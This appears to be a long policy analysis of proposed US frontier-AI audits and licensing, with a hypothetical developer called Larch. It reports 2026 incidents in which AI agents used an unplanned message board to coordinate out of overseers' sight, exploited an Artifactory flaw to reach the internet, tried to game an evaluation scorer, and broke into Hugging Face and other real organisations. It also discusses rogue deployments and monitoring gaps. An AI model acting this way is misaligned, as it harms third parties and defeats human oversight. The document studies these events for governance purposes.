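Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It contains two kinds of audit. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would need a yearly compliance audit much like the Illinois one. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period would also need a continuing assessment by an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the under secretary of commerce. If Larch's three-year totals were $3.5 billion in revenue and $6 billion in spending, it would need only the compliance audit.

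The verifier assesses whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Most of the approval proposals pay much less attention to benefits. But the definition would be hard to apply, because a verifier would have to weigh, for example, an uncertain gain in medical research against a small chance of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

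The verifier must report at least every six months. The government and the company receive each report at the same time, so the company can't negotiate changes before the government sees it. The company then has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that is enough. If the verifier decides that new information invalidates an earlier favourable conclusion, it must send a new report within seven days. If Larch had been large enough to need a verifier, this rule could have prompted a report after the November deception, before the next scheduled assessment. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment after a serious incident or a substantial modification, such as October's training.

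Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far. He likes that it licenses verifiers to judge whether a framework is adequate instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan of its tests and methods, and the under secretary would have to find every part adequate. A verifier could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act. Standards could therefore change without a new law. Two verifiers could also use different methods, and a developer could choose the one it expected to be more lenient.

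The bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms would accept the work, because one missed danger could bankrupt them. But the protection would also cover careless verifiers, so the threat of losing their licence would have to be their main reason to take care. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. The essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* welcomes this as a lesson from finance.

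Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations and would override state safeguards. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the bill, as introduced, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave general laws and rules for AI users in place. Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, defended uniform standards as better than a patchwork of 50 state laws.

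On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version. It would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would also widen incident reporting and give companies new disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build further models with few people involved. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of the month.

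Someone would have to decide which state laws count as stronger. The Illinois audit and the federal compliance audit check much the same things but apply to different companies. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years could need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal thresholds. The Illinois law would be stronger for that company, but the federal verifier would be the tougher check on the largest developers.

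The original bill was still in committee when Trahan published her summary. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a combined AI package that the House could vote on in December. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Trahan will then be in the majority and could introduce her own version, but the December panellists doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

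A possible alternative, the SAFE AI Act, is at an even earlier stage. In November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of the act. The outline imposes no duties, and they can still change any part of it before they introduce a bill.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company could go back on its public promise and dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

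| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in effect from January 2027 | None required |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | In committee, and lapses in early January | Yearly for large developers, with a licensed verifier reporting at least every six months for the largest |
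| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Summary only | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline only | No duty yet |
| White House Accord | Voluntary promise | An external auditor, with no legal duty to keep one |

### Whether a bad report changes anything

Critics of this approach can point out that a company can go on selling a model even after an auditor has described its dangers in detail. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a stolen model, a loss of control or certain kinds of deception within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* makes a similar complaint about the bill, that the government would learn a lot but could "still only act on large events".

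Defenders can answer that a bad report would have legal consequences. The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation and for each day it continues. The attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance. If an auditor found that Larch had broken one promise for 60 days, the penalty could reach $60 million, or 3% of its annual revenue. The same penalty would be about 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion a year, so the court order would probably matter more to that company. Neither remedy would apply to a company that kept a weak promise, unless the under secretary's minimum requirements had made the promise stronger.

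Supporters also argue that companies fix problems without being ordered to. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in unreleased models, and that the developers dealt with them before release. This is good evidence that outside testing can help, although those testers examined models before launch, while a yearly compliance audit mostly reviews past conduct. It also gives little indication of what a developer would do if the fix meant delaying a product by six months.

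Customers and insurers could supply some of the missing pressure. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their contracts for AI, especially in health and defence. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer with a bad report, which might hurt the developer more than a fine. This pressure works best when buyers can switch to another developer. If Larch had the only model that could do a particular job, many customers would probably renew their contracts despite a bad report.

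The FRONTIER Act's most direct answer is to require a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Developers still wouldn't need permission beforehand, but much of the objection still holds, because the Act relies on a power to stop a model as well as on the audit. The duty to refer would also apply only to the largest developers' verifiers. Larch's compliance auditor would have no such duty, and the Secretary might first read about the danger in the report that Larch published up to 30 days after receiving it.

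## The case against licensing AI developers

Opponents of licensing think developers should stay free to train and release models without government permission, as they are under the audit laws. Their best-known arguments date from 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable model available. Later events have strengthened some of these arguments and weakened others.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made one of the fullest cases against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). The essay began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper that proposed licences. Howard argues that if AI progress stalls, licensing would be unnecessary and might enrich a few companies, which he thinks society could live with. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing would help determine who controls it, and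 that might be impossible to undo. He therefore thinks licensing would do the most damage in the future its advocates worry about most.

### Needing permission to catch up

The most familiar objection is that licensing gives established companies an advantage over new ones. Howard points out that a newcomer would have to apply for a licence before it could develop a model as good as the leaders'. He also expects companies to capture the regulator, because a small board would decide who could build the technology and every developer would want to influence that board. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) add that licensed companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

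Delay could hurt a newcomer more than any licence fee. If a start-up had committed to renting chips for $100 million a month and its licence took six months to arrive, it would spend $600 million before it could start training. Meanwhile, Larch, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, could keep selling its existing model. Larch's engineers might also have helped write the tests that the start-up has to pass, since few other people would know how.

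Advocates reply that only companies near the frontier would need a licence, and that such companies can afford the paperwork. This protects small firms, but the exemption ends just as a start-up becomes a serious competitor. Legislators could instead license only companies that are already large. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, discuss a 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would have required licences only for "dominant" platforms, those with many users and high sales. As they point out, OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a rule like this can miss an important new model. When the newcomer is the one with the dangerous model, a law can't both exempt it and control the danger. (A later section examines whether licensing has kept new firms out of other industries.)

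### OpenAI's changing position

Critics who suspect that licensing serves established companies often point to OpenAI. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Graham asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether tools like his should need a licence. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). He also agreed that the licensing agency should be able to take a licence away. The following month, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the lobbying for licences could be seen as regulatory capture.

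Two years later, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be. Altman said it would be "disastrous", according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press. He argued that if rules prevented American companies from making the best products, people would use products made elsewhere. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, agreed, although in 2023 Microsoft had proposed licences for large models and data centres. When another senator asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far.

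In 2026 OpenAI moved part of the way back. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June, proposed that the government evaluate the most capable models before release and that large developers undergo annual audits. The evaluators could recommend changes but not block a release, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could go ahead. Eight days later Anthropic proposed testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, which would let the government block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. These two leading developers therefore disagree on whether the government should be able to block a release, the most important power in this debate.

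In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 requiring companies to notify the victims when a model got past another organisation's security during development or testing (Fortune, 2026). On 9 September it called for mandatory national rules. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) linked the call to such incidents and to OpenAI's concern that AI could speed up its own development. The company's position statement, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), says the rules should apply to a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories and exempt start-ups.

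OpenAI's critics can explain its changes of position as self-interest. The company supported licensing when it had the leading model, then opposed prior approval before the Senate in 2025. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) noted that another party now controlled the Senate, which was preoccupied with a global AI race. In 2026 OpenAI asked for rules that would bind its rivals but couldn't stop it from releasing a model. A more generous explanation is that the facts had changed. Lehane says the company reconsidered some Californian bills because of a recent jump in capabilities, and its own agents had just shown why stricter rules might be needed. Public statements can't settle which explanation is right, but OpenAI's strong opposition to prior approval in 2025 is odd if it wanted licences mainly to keep competitors out.

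OpenAI's motives are also weak evidence about whether licensing would work, because a rule can benefit OpenAI and still protect the public. It is inconsistent to dismiss Altman's 2023 testimony as self-interested but treat his 2025 testimony as impartial, or to do the reverse. His changes of mind are a good reason for legislators to seek evidence from people who don't sell models.

### Regulating what people do with a model

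Howard's second argument is that a frontier model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen. Nobody can make a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat, and the law punishes the blackmailer rather than requiring manufacturers to try. Howard describes a model as a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers and does nothing until somebody connects it to something. He would therefore regulate, for example, a hospital that uses a model to treat patients, but not the training of the model.

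Guha and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering how a regulator would test a model. Crash tests work because engineers know how cars crash. But a frontier model has no set use, so officials testing it before release would have to guess what millions of people might do with it. Regulators find it easier to judge AI built for a particular purpose. The FDA, for example, had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024.

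Critics also question whether regulation should target models. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students with no scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and explained how to make them. Guha and colleagues found much the same guidance on Wikipedia, and suggested that controls on laboratories and suppliers might do more good. Their comparison is now less reassuring. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These safeguards were precautions and didn't prove that the models could do so. The argument for controlling laboratories holds however capable models become.

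Howard goes further and says that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model can't cause harm until someone uses it. The break-in at Hugging Face makes this hard to accept, since OpenAI's agents did it during an internal test with no customer involved. Howard could answer that giving an agent tools and network access counts as using it, so a rule on dangerous uses could cover the test. That seems reasonable, but officials enforcing such a rule would have to inspect a developer's experiments before release, which is much of what licensing advocates want.

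Advocates also reject the comparison with pens and computers, because a capable model could supply the expertise that an attacker lacks, and punishment would come too late. They want to check the few companies that can build such a model, because nobody could check all its users. This reply is strong for weapons and hacking, but much weaker for areas such as hiring and lending, where the harm depends on how a business uses the model.

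### Models that anyone can download

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments couldn't enforce a licence for long. Anyone planning to misuse a model would ignore the requirement. The government could make data centres report large training runs, but the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling, so officials would have to monitor ever smaller runs. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $23 million in seven years.

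They estimated that training Falcon, one of the best open language models of 2023, would cost less than $1 million, using 384 chips for two months. This assumes the lower end of the prices they quoted for renting the chips from Amazon. At the upper end, it would cost about $2.3 million. Many organisations could afford either sum. They concluded that licensing would, at most, "buy a few years of time".

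Open-weight models, which anyone can download and which cannot be recalled after release, have since strengthened this argument. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open-weight reasoning model, which an American licensing law would not have stopped. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. Its 2024 estimate, which used a different method, was about a year. Lehane wrote in September 2026 that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier, but he expects them to get increasingly close to today's frontier.

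Howard's version of the argument has proved weaker. He suggested that people around the world could pool their home computers, including their gaming graphics chips, to train powerful models. Enforcing a licence would then require surveillance of ordinary people's machines. But the leading developers still train their models in enormous data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. A government can therefore find the companies most likely to reach a dangerous capability first, even if it can't stop others from reaching it later.

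The value of a licence then depends largely on how much later the foreign equivalent arrives. Suppose Larch finishes a model that is unusually good at hacking, and foreign developers are three months from releasing a free equivalent. A 60-day review, the longest that the American AI Security Act would allow, would leave about a month between Larch's release and theirs. If the foreign developers were two years behind, the same review would use up only a small part of Larch's lead, and software companies would have time to repair the weaknesses that the model had found. OpenAI calls such a period a "defenders window", and advocates can fairly say that a few years of it would be valuable. Three months would be much less valuable, especially to a hospital that takes a year to replace its software.

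Even a well-enforced licensing system would need a rule for open-weight models. Lehane says that safety rules for frontier models should not become "open-weights policy by another name", but that may be hard to avoid. If the law requires a licence for any model with a certain dangerous capability, open-weight models will eventually need one. Howard points out that their developers could never offer the same safety guarantees as a company that controls access, because anybody could retrain the model. The law might therefore amount to a ban on releasing them. If the threshold instead rises as frontier models improve, open-weight models could gain the same dangerous capability without ever needing a licence.

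Guha and colleagues expect companies abroad to evade an American licence. Governments that tried to restrict exports of sensitive software found it so hard to track that they turned to controlling hardware, and some companies then altered their products to avoid those controls. Advocates of licensing would reply that the risk of evasion is a reason to pursue international agreements alongside a national licence. Altman told Graham in 2023 that any controls would need to have global effect.

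Licensing could shut out competitors and still be unenforceable against others if start-ups at home obeyed the law while criminals and foreign developers ignored it. That would be the worst outcome for the public, because the country would lose competition and gain little safety. But the better a government becomes at enforcing a licence, the more the licence restricts competition and the more danger it can prevent, so the objections about competition and enforcement can't both apply fully.

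### The danger of having only a few developers

Opponents also argue that licensing could make AI more dangerous by concentrating it in a few companies. Howard's main concern is the difference between having a model and having an account with the company that runs it. A customer can ask the model questions within limits the company sets. Someone with the trained parameters can retrain the model, study how it works, remove its safeguards and use it to build a better one. If models become extremely powerful, people who want power will try to steal the parameters or get jobs at the licensed companies and the agencies that oversee them.

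An earlier essay by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. Kapoor and Narayanan describe more everyday versions of this problem. If thousands of apps rely on the same model, one security flaw could expose them all. If most employers use the same model to screen job applicants, someone rejected by one of them may be rejected by all of them. A few developers could also decide which opinions chatbots express to millions of people.

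Howard would spread access widely instead. He argues that most people have good intentions and could use powerful models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Outsiders have often done this for open-source software, finding flaws that the original programmers missed. But this works best when defenders can act quickly. A programmer can fix a flaw and send the repair to millions of computers within days, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and produce, so defenders might not be able to stop a pathogen in time even if they vastly outnumbered the attackers.

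Licensing advocates can also point out that AI became concentrated without any licences. Howard himself describes how Google benefits from its data, chips and data centres, and how companies with the best models can use them to build better ones. Refusing to license developers wouldn't remove these advantages. Lehane argues that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, because laboratories now largely write their own rules. This argument serves OpenAI's interests, but it has some force, because if insiders with full access are the danger, somebody outside the company needs to know what they are doing. Under OpenAI's blueprint, independent assessors would examine highly capable models that companies use only internally.

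That argument supports supervision more than licensing. A supervisor could inspect Larch's internal models without deciding who else may build one. Advocates of licensing therefore need to show that the power to refuse a licence adds enough safety to justify any further concentration it causes. Licence conditions could reduce the harm, for example by requiring developers to give independent researchers access to their models, or by separating AI developers from other businesses, as Jayapal proposes. These conditions would work only if the authority was willing to enforce them against very powerful companies.

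### What opponents would do instead

Most opponents of licensing want other kinds of regulation. Howard supports rules on high-risk uses, such as medicine. He would also make people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and require safety checks and audits before some of these connections. To help customers use models safely, developers could publish information about how they built them, much as food companies print nutrition labels.

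He would also protect the things attackers need and the things they want to damage. If a benchtop DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, he argues, securing every such printer would be a big job but much less intrusive than controlling every computer. In 2026 California's legislature passed a similar bill, AB 1864, which would make companies that sell synthetic genes or benchtop synthesis machines follow federal screening standards. OpenAI endorsed it in September. The screening would protect people even from an attacker who used a downloaded model. Licensing advocates can support the bill too, but they would point out that hackers don't need to order materials.

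In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor again opposed trying to restrict powerful AI to a few developers, and argued that governments should make society more resilient to misuse and accidents. In cybersecurity, for instance, defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. This approach doesn't require predicting which model will be dangerous, but many separate organisations would have to make repairs in time.

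Liability is harder to design than it sounds. Howard says that toolmakers aren't usually held responsible for what others do with their tools, unless they were negligent or clearly contributed to the harm. Under that rule, Larch would have only a weak financial reason to prevent misuse. Making Larch pay for all harm from misuse would give it a much stronger reason, but an open-weight developer can't monitor its users and might have to stop releasing models. And no company can pay for damage that far exceeds its assets.

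Guha and colleagues prefer measures that help the government learn. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on their work, recommends reporting of harmful incidents and outside audits under government oversight, which it says would let officials discover risks and check companies' claims without many more staff. It also warns that a single AI regulator could duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies. Two of Guha's co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Rishi Bommasani, later helped write California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI. That report recommended similar measures and influenced SB 53, which made some of them law.

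Incident reporting works well if small accidents come before large ones. The Hugging Face break-in alarmed legislators without killing anyone, so it gave them a chance to act. Licensing advocates worry that the first clear warning of another danger could be a catastrophe. Howard thought in 2023 that there was plenty of time to learn, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%. By September 2026, OpenAI was saying that its agents could do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. This makes waiting for more evidence riskier than it seemed in 2023, though it doesn't disprove the forecast.

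Guha and colleagues don't rule out licensing, but they suggest first running a trial, known as a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision before release. Larch could test its July model in the sandbox while officials worked out which tests revealed real dangers and how often an update changed the results. If officials still couldn't say what a model must do to pass, the legislature would learn this before it forbade anyone to build one without a licence.

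## How quickly an approval or audit goes out of date

A sandbox trial, a release review and an annual audit each describe a model or a company when it was examined. Supporters of continuous supervision argue that in AI these descriptions go out of date too quickly, because a danger can arise between checks. The events of 2026 are a fair test of this claim. One leading developer publishes its launch dates, and two have published accounts of what went wrong in their own testing.

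### Thirteen launch dates in one year

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list 11 dates from February to October on which the company launched a new version of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), which cover its service for software developers, list two more. All 13 dates would have fallen between an auditor's visits on 1 January and 31 December.

| Launch date in 2026 | Claude models | Days until an audit on 31 December |
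|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Opus 4.6 | 329 |
| 17 February | Sonnet 4.6 | 317 |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 268 |
| 16 April | Opus 4.7 | 259 |
| 28 May | Opus 4.8 | 217 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 205 |
| 30 June | Sonnet 5 | 184 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | 160 |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 121 |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 | 100 |
| 28 September | Sonnet 5.5 | 94 |
| 7 October | Haiku 5.5 | 85 |
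| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 52 |

An annual audit looks back over the whole year, so the auditor would still review these launches, but on average about six months after they happened. By December Opus 4.6 would have had four successors. The auditor could still find out whether Anthropic had tested it properly in February, but any advice about its safeguards would come too late for customers who had moved to a newer version.

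Counting launches overstates change in some ways, because Haiku 5.5 is a small, cheap model and Anthropic presented Opus 5.5 as roughly equal to Fable 5.1 on most work. It also misses changes made without a launch. In October, Anthropic began letting customers' agents write programs that coordinate many other agents, which could make an existing model more powerful. Anthropic also suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after launching them, and restored it on 1 July.

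The same calendar would strain a system of release reviews. Anthropic's longest gap between launches was 49 days, shorter than the 60 days the American AI Security Act would allow for a review. If the company had submitted every model 60 days before its launch, then at the end of August officials would have been reviewing five Claude models at once.

Capabilities also change a great deal in a year. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, which is about 17-fold growth in a year. Later estimates from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months, or eightfold growth in a year. At those rates, a developer whose models could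 manage two-hour tasks at one annual audit would have models that could manage tasks of 16 to 34 hours at the next. These estimates are rough, since METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and danger doesn't rise in proportion to task length. But they suggest that an auditor's finding that a model can't do something shouldn't be trusted for a year.

Findings about how a company works may last longer. If an auditor reports in January that nobody has clear authority to stop a test, that could easily still be true in July.

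### From a note in May to a break-in in July

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI traced the behaviour to training runs in May (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). It had run its agents in isolated virtual computers and meant most of them to work offline and separately, but they could install software through a service called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. More agents found the notes and added their own, creating a message board that OpenAI had not planned.

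By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff connected it to a cybersecurity evaluation and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' heavy use knocked Artifactory out of service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The leaders handling the incident didn't realise how significant the message board was.

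The agents had built a new board by the next day. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and they were looking for a way to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked more than to steal its answers. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July, so their findings don't cover the earlier training runs or the quality of OpenAI's response.

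Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI received the alert that led it to its own agents. It connected them to the break-in on 20 July and announced this on 21 July, 70 days after the first note and ten days after the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

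OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by 24 July had found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. The review covered 141,006 test runs, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. Neither company had noticed the break-ins, and neither had the two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account.

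In one case, Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into the third organisation, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two companies were slow for different reasons. OpenAI's staff saw the problem several times but misjudged it. Anthropic did not start looking until about three months had passed, and then found its problem within two days.

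### What each kind of check would have caught

A release review would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI described it as an internal research prototype it didn't intend to release, and only a few of its staff used it. Under the American AI Security Act, OpenAI would have had no reason to submit it to the government. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, played a smaller part, and officials reviewing it before its release might well have discovered its hacking ability. But that review would have covered what customers could do with the model, and OpenAI was testing it without many of the safeguards that customers encounter.

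Release reviews could cause more accidents of this kind. To learn how dangerous a model is, testers switch off some of its safeguards and ask it to hack something. A law that requires more of these tests therefore needs to say how developers must contain them. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add such language to the bill after the July attack. A containment rule would apply all year, regardless of when audits take place.

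Approval before training would at least cover models that a company keeps for itself. OpenAI trained its prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents, so an official who read the plan might have asked how staff would stop agents from cooperating when they shouldn't. But much of the bad behaviour developed later. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the prototype, it found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common as the run went on. A safety case written in April couldn't have included this finding. Testing partly trained copies, as Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023, would have been more likely to find the problem.

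Approving models one at a time can also miss risks that one model leaves on the company's computers for another to exploit. On 19 July agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Officials who had studied only the second model's parameters and test scores wouldn't have known that the keys were there. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument for regulating the company as a whole.

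An annual auditor who visited in January 2026 would have come four months before the first note and would not have returned until six months after the attack. The January audit could still have been useful. OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many of its training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on the evaluations in which the attack happened. If that gap existed in January, an auditor could have reported it without predicting what the agents would do in July. OpenAI says that its current version of the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic because the company made it with hindsight, but an auditor's advice to close the gap would still have been sound.

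The same is true of a licence that came up for renewal in January, except that the authority could have made better monitoring a condition of renewal.

Continuous supervisors with access to OpenAI's alerts and incident records would have had more opportunities to learn of the problem, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. They might have connected the May observations with the later alerts, which the leaders of OpenAI's response apparently didn't do. If they had the power to give orders, they could also have kept the evaluations closed after 5 July. However, OpenAI's staff had the same evidence and knew the systems better, so supervisors might not have understood it either. Anthropic had no alert to pass on, so a supervisor there would have had to ask whether the test machines were really offline, and then have somebody try the connection.

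Incident reporting has a similar limit. A law that requires a report within 72 hours helps only once somebody recognises an incident. OpenAI went public the day after it connected its agents with Hugging Face, so a deadline would have gained very little. A report in June would have been valuable, but the staff on call then didn't think the run needed to stop.

### Models that never go on sale

Anthropic's third incident also involved an internal research model, so a law that applies only at release would not have covered it either. California and New York partly address this by requiring regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

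For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed each of four companies as a whole, and designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals instead of tying it to product launches. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI volunteered access to their most capable internal models and told METR how they used and monitored them. METR examined whether these models, acting as agents, could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

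METR's assessment period ended on 16 March. OpenAI's agents left their first note eight weeks later and attacked Hugging Face in week seventeen. METR had correctly predicted the direction of events, warning that it expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. But its plan to repeat the assessment in late 2026 was only tentative. Even a good assessment of internal models, with an accurate forecast, would therefore have left the companies unexamined during the summer, when the forecast began to come true.

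### How long a fault stays hidden

A simple calculation shows how the frequency of checks and their quality combine. Suppose a regulator checks a company every T months, and each check has a probability d of finding a fault that is present. A fault that arises at a random time waits T/2 months, on average, for the first check. It then takes 1/d checks on average to find it, just as it takes two tosses of a coin on average to get heads. The first check comes after the initial wait, and each of the other 1/d − 1 checks adds another T months. The expected delay is therefore:

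T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

Annual audits that each have a 50% chance of finding a fault take an average of 18 months to find it after it appears. Raising that chance to 90% cuts the average delay to about 7.3 months, while monthly checks with only a 20% chance take 4.5 months. Annual audits that never missed a fault would still take six months on average, and monthly checks would find faults sooner than that if each caught just 16% of the faults present.

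Eighteen months is longer than some models stay available. Anthropic scheduled Opus 4.1, dated August 2025, for retirement in August 2026. Such a model could be retired before an annual auditor found a typical fault in it, although the fault might carry over to the next model.

At OpenAI, the agents reached the internet on 26 May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Monthly checks, each with a 20% chance of finding the problem, would on average have taken until about October to find it. Weekly checks of the same quality would have taken about a month, leaving two weeks to stop the agents. So moving from annual to monthly checks would probably not have been enough. The checks would also have had to be better or very frequent.

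The formula assumes, often wrongly, that checks are independent, so that a fault which escapes one check is no more likely than any other to escape the next. If a supervisor runs the same test every month, a model that passes because of a flaw in the test will probably keep passing. Suppose each monthly check has a 40% chance of finding any given fault in one half of all faults, and no chance of finding those in the other half. A new fault still has a 20% chance, on average, of being found at its first check. If the checks were independent, only about 7% of faults would survive twelve of them, but in this example about 50% would. The average delay would be infinite, because some faults would never be found.

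More frequent checks therefore help most when they differ from one another. A supervisor could have software read the logs every day, and once a year bring in people who have never seen the company's tests to attack the system in their own way. The annual visit would look slow on the formula, but it might be the only one with a chance of finding what the software can't see. (The next section looks at why a check may fail to find a fault.)

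The formula also measures only the time until somebody finds the fault, not the time until somebody acts on it. OpenAI's staff had found the message board two weeks before the attack. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like this could achieve more than a new layer of inspection if staff follow it even when a pause is expensive.

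The formula also doesn't apply well to sudden events. Regular checks had a chance of finding the message board because it lasted for weeks. The attack lasted three days, so even a perfect monthly check would probably have found it only afterwards. This is a reason to look for the conditions that make an attack possible.

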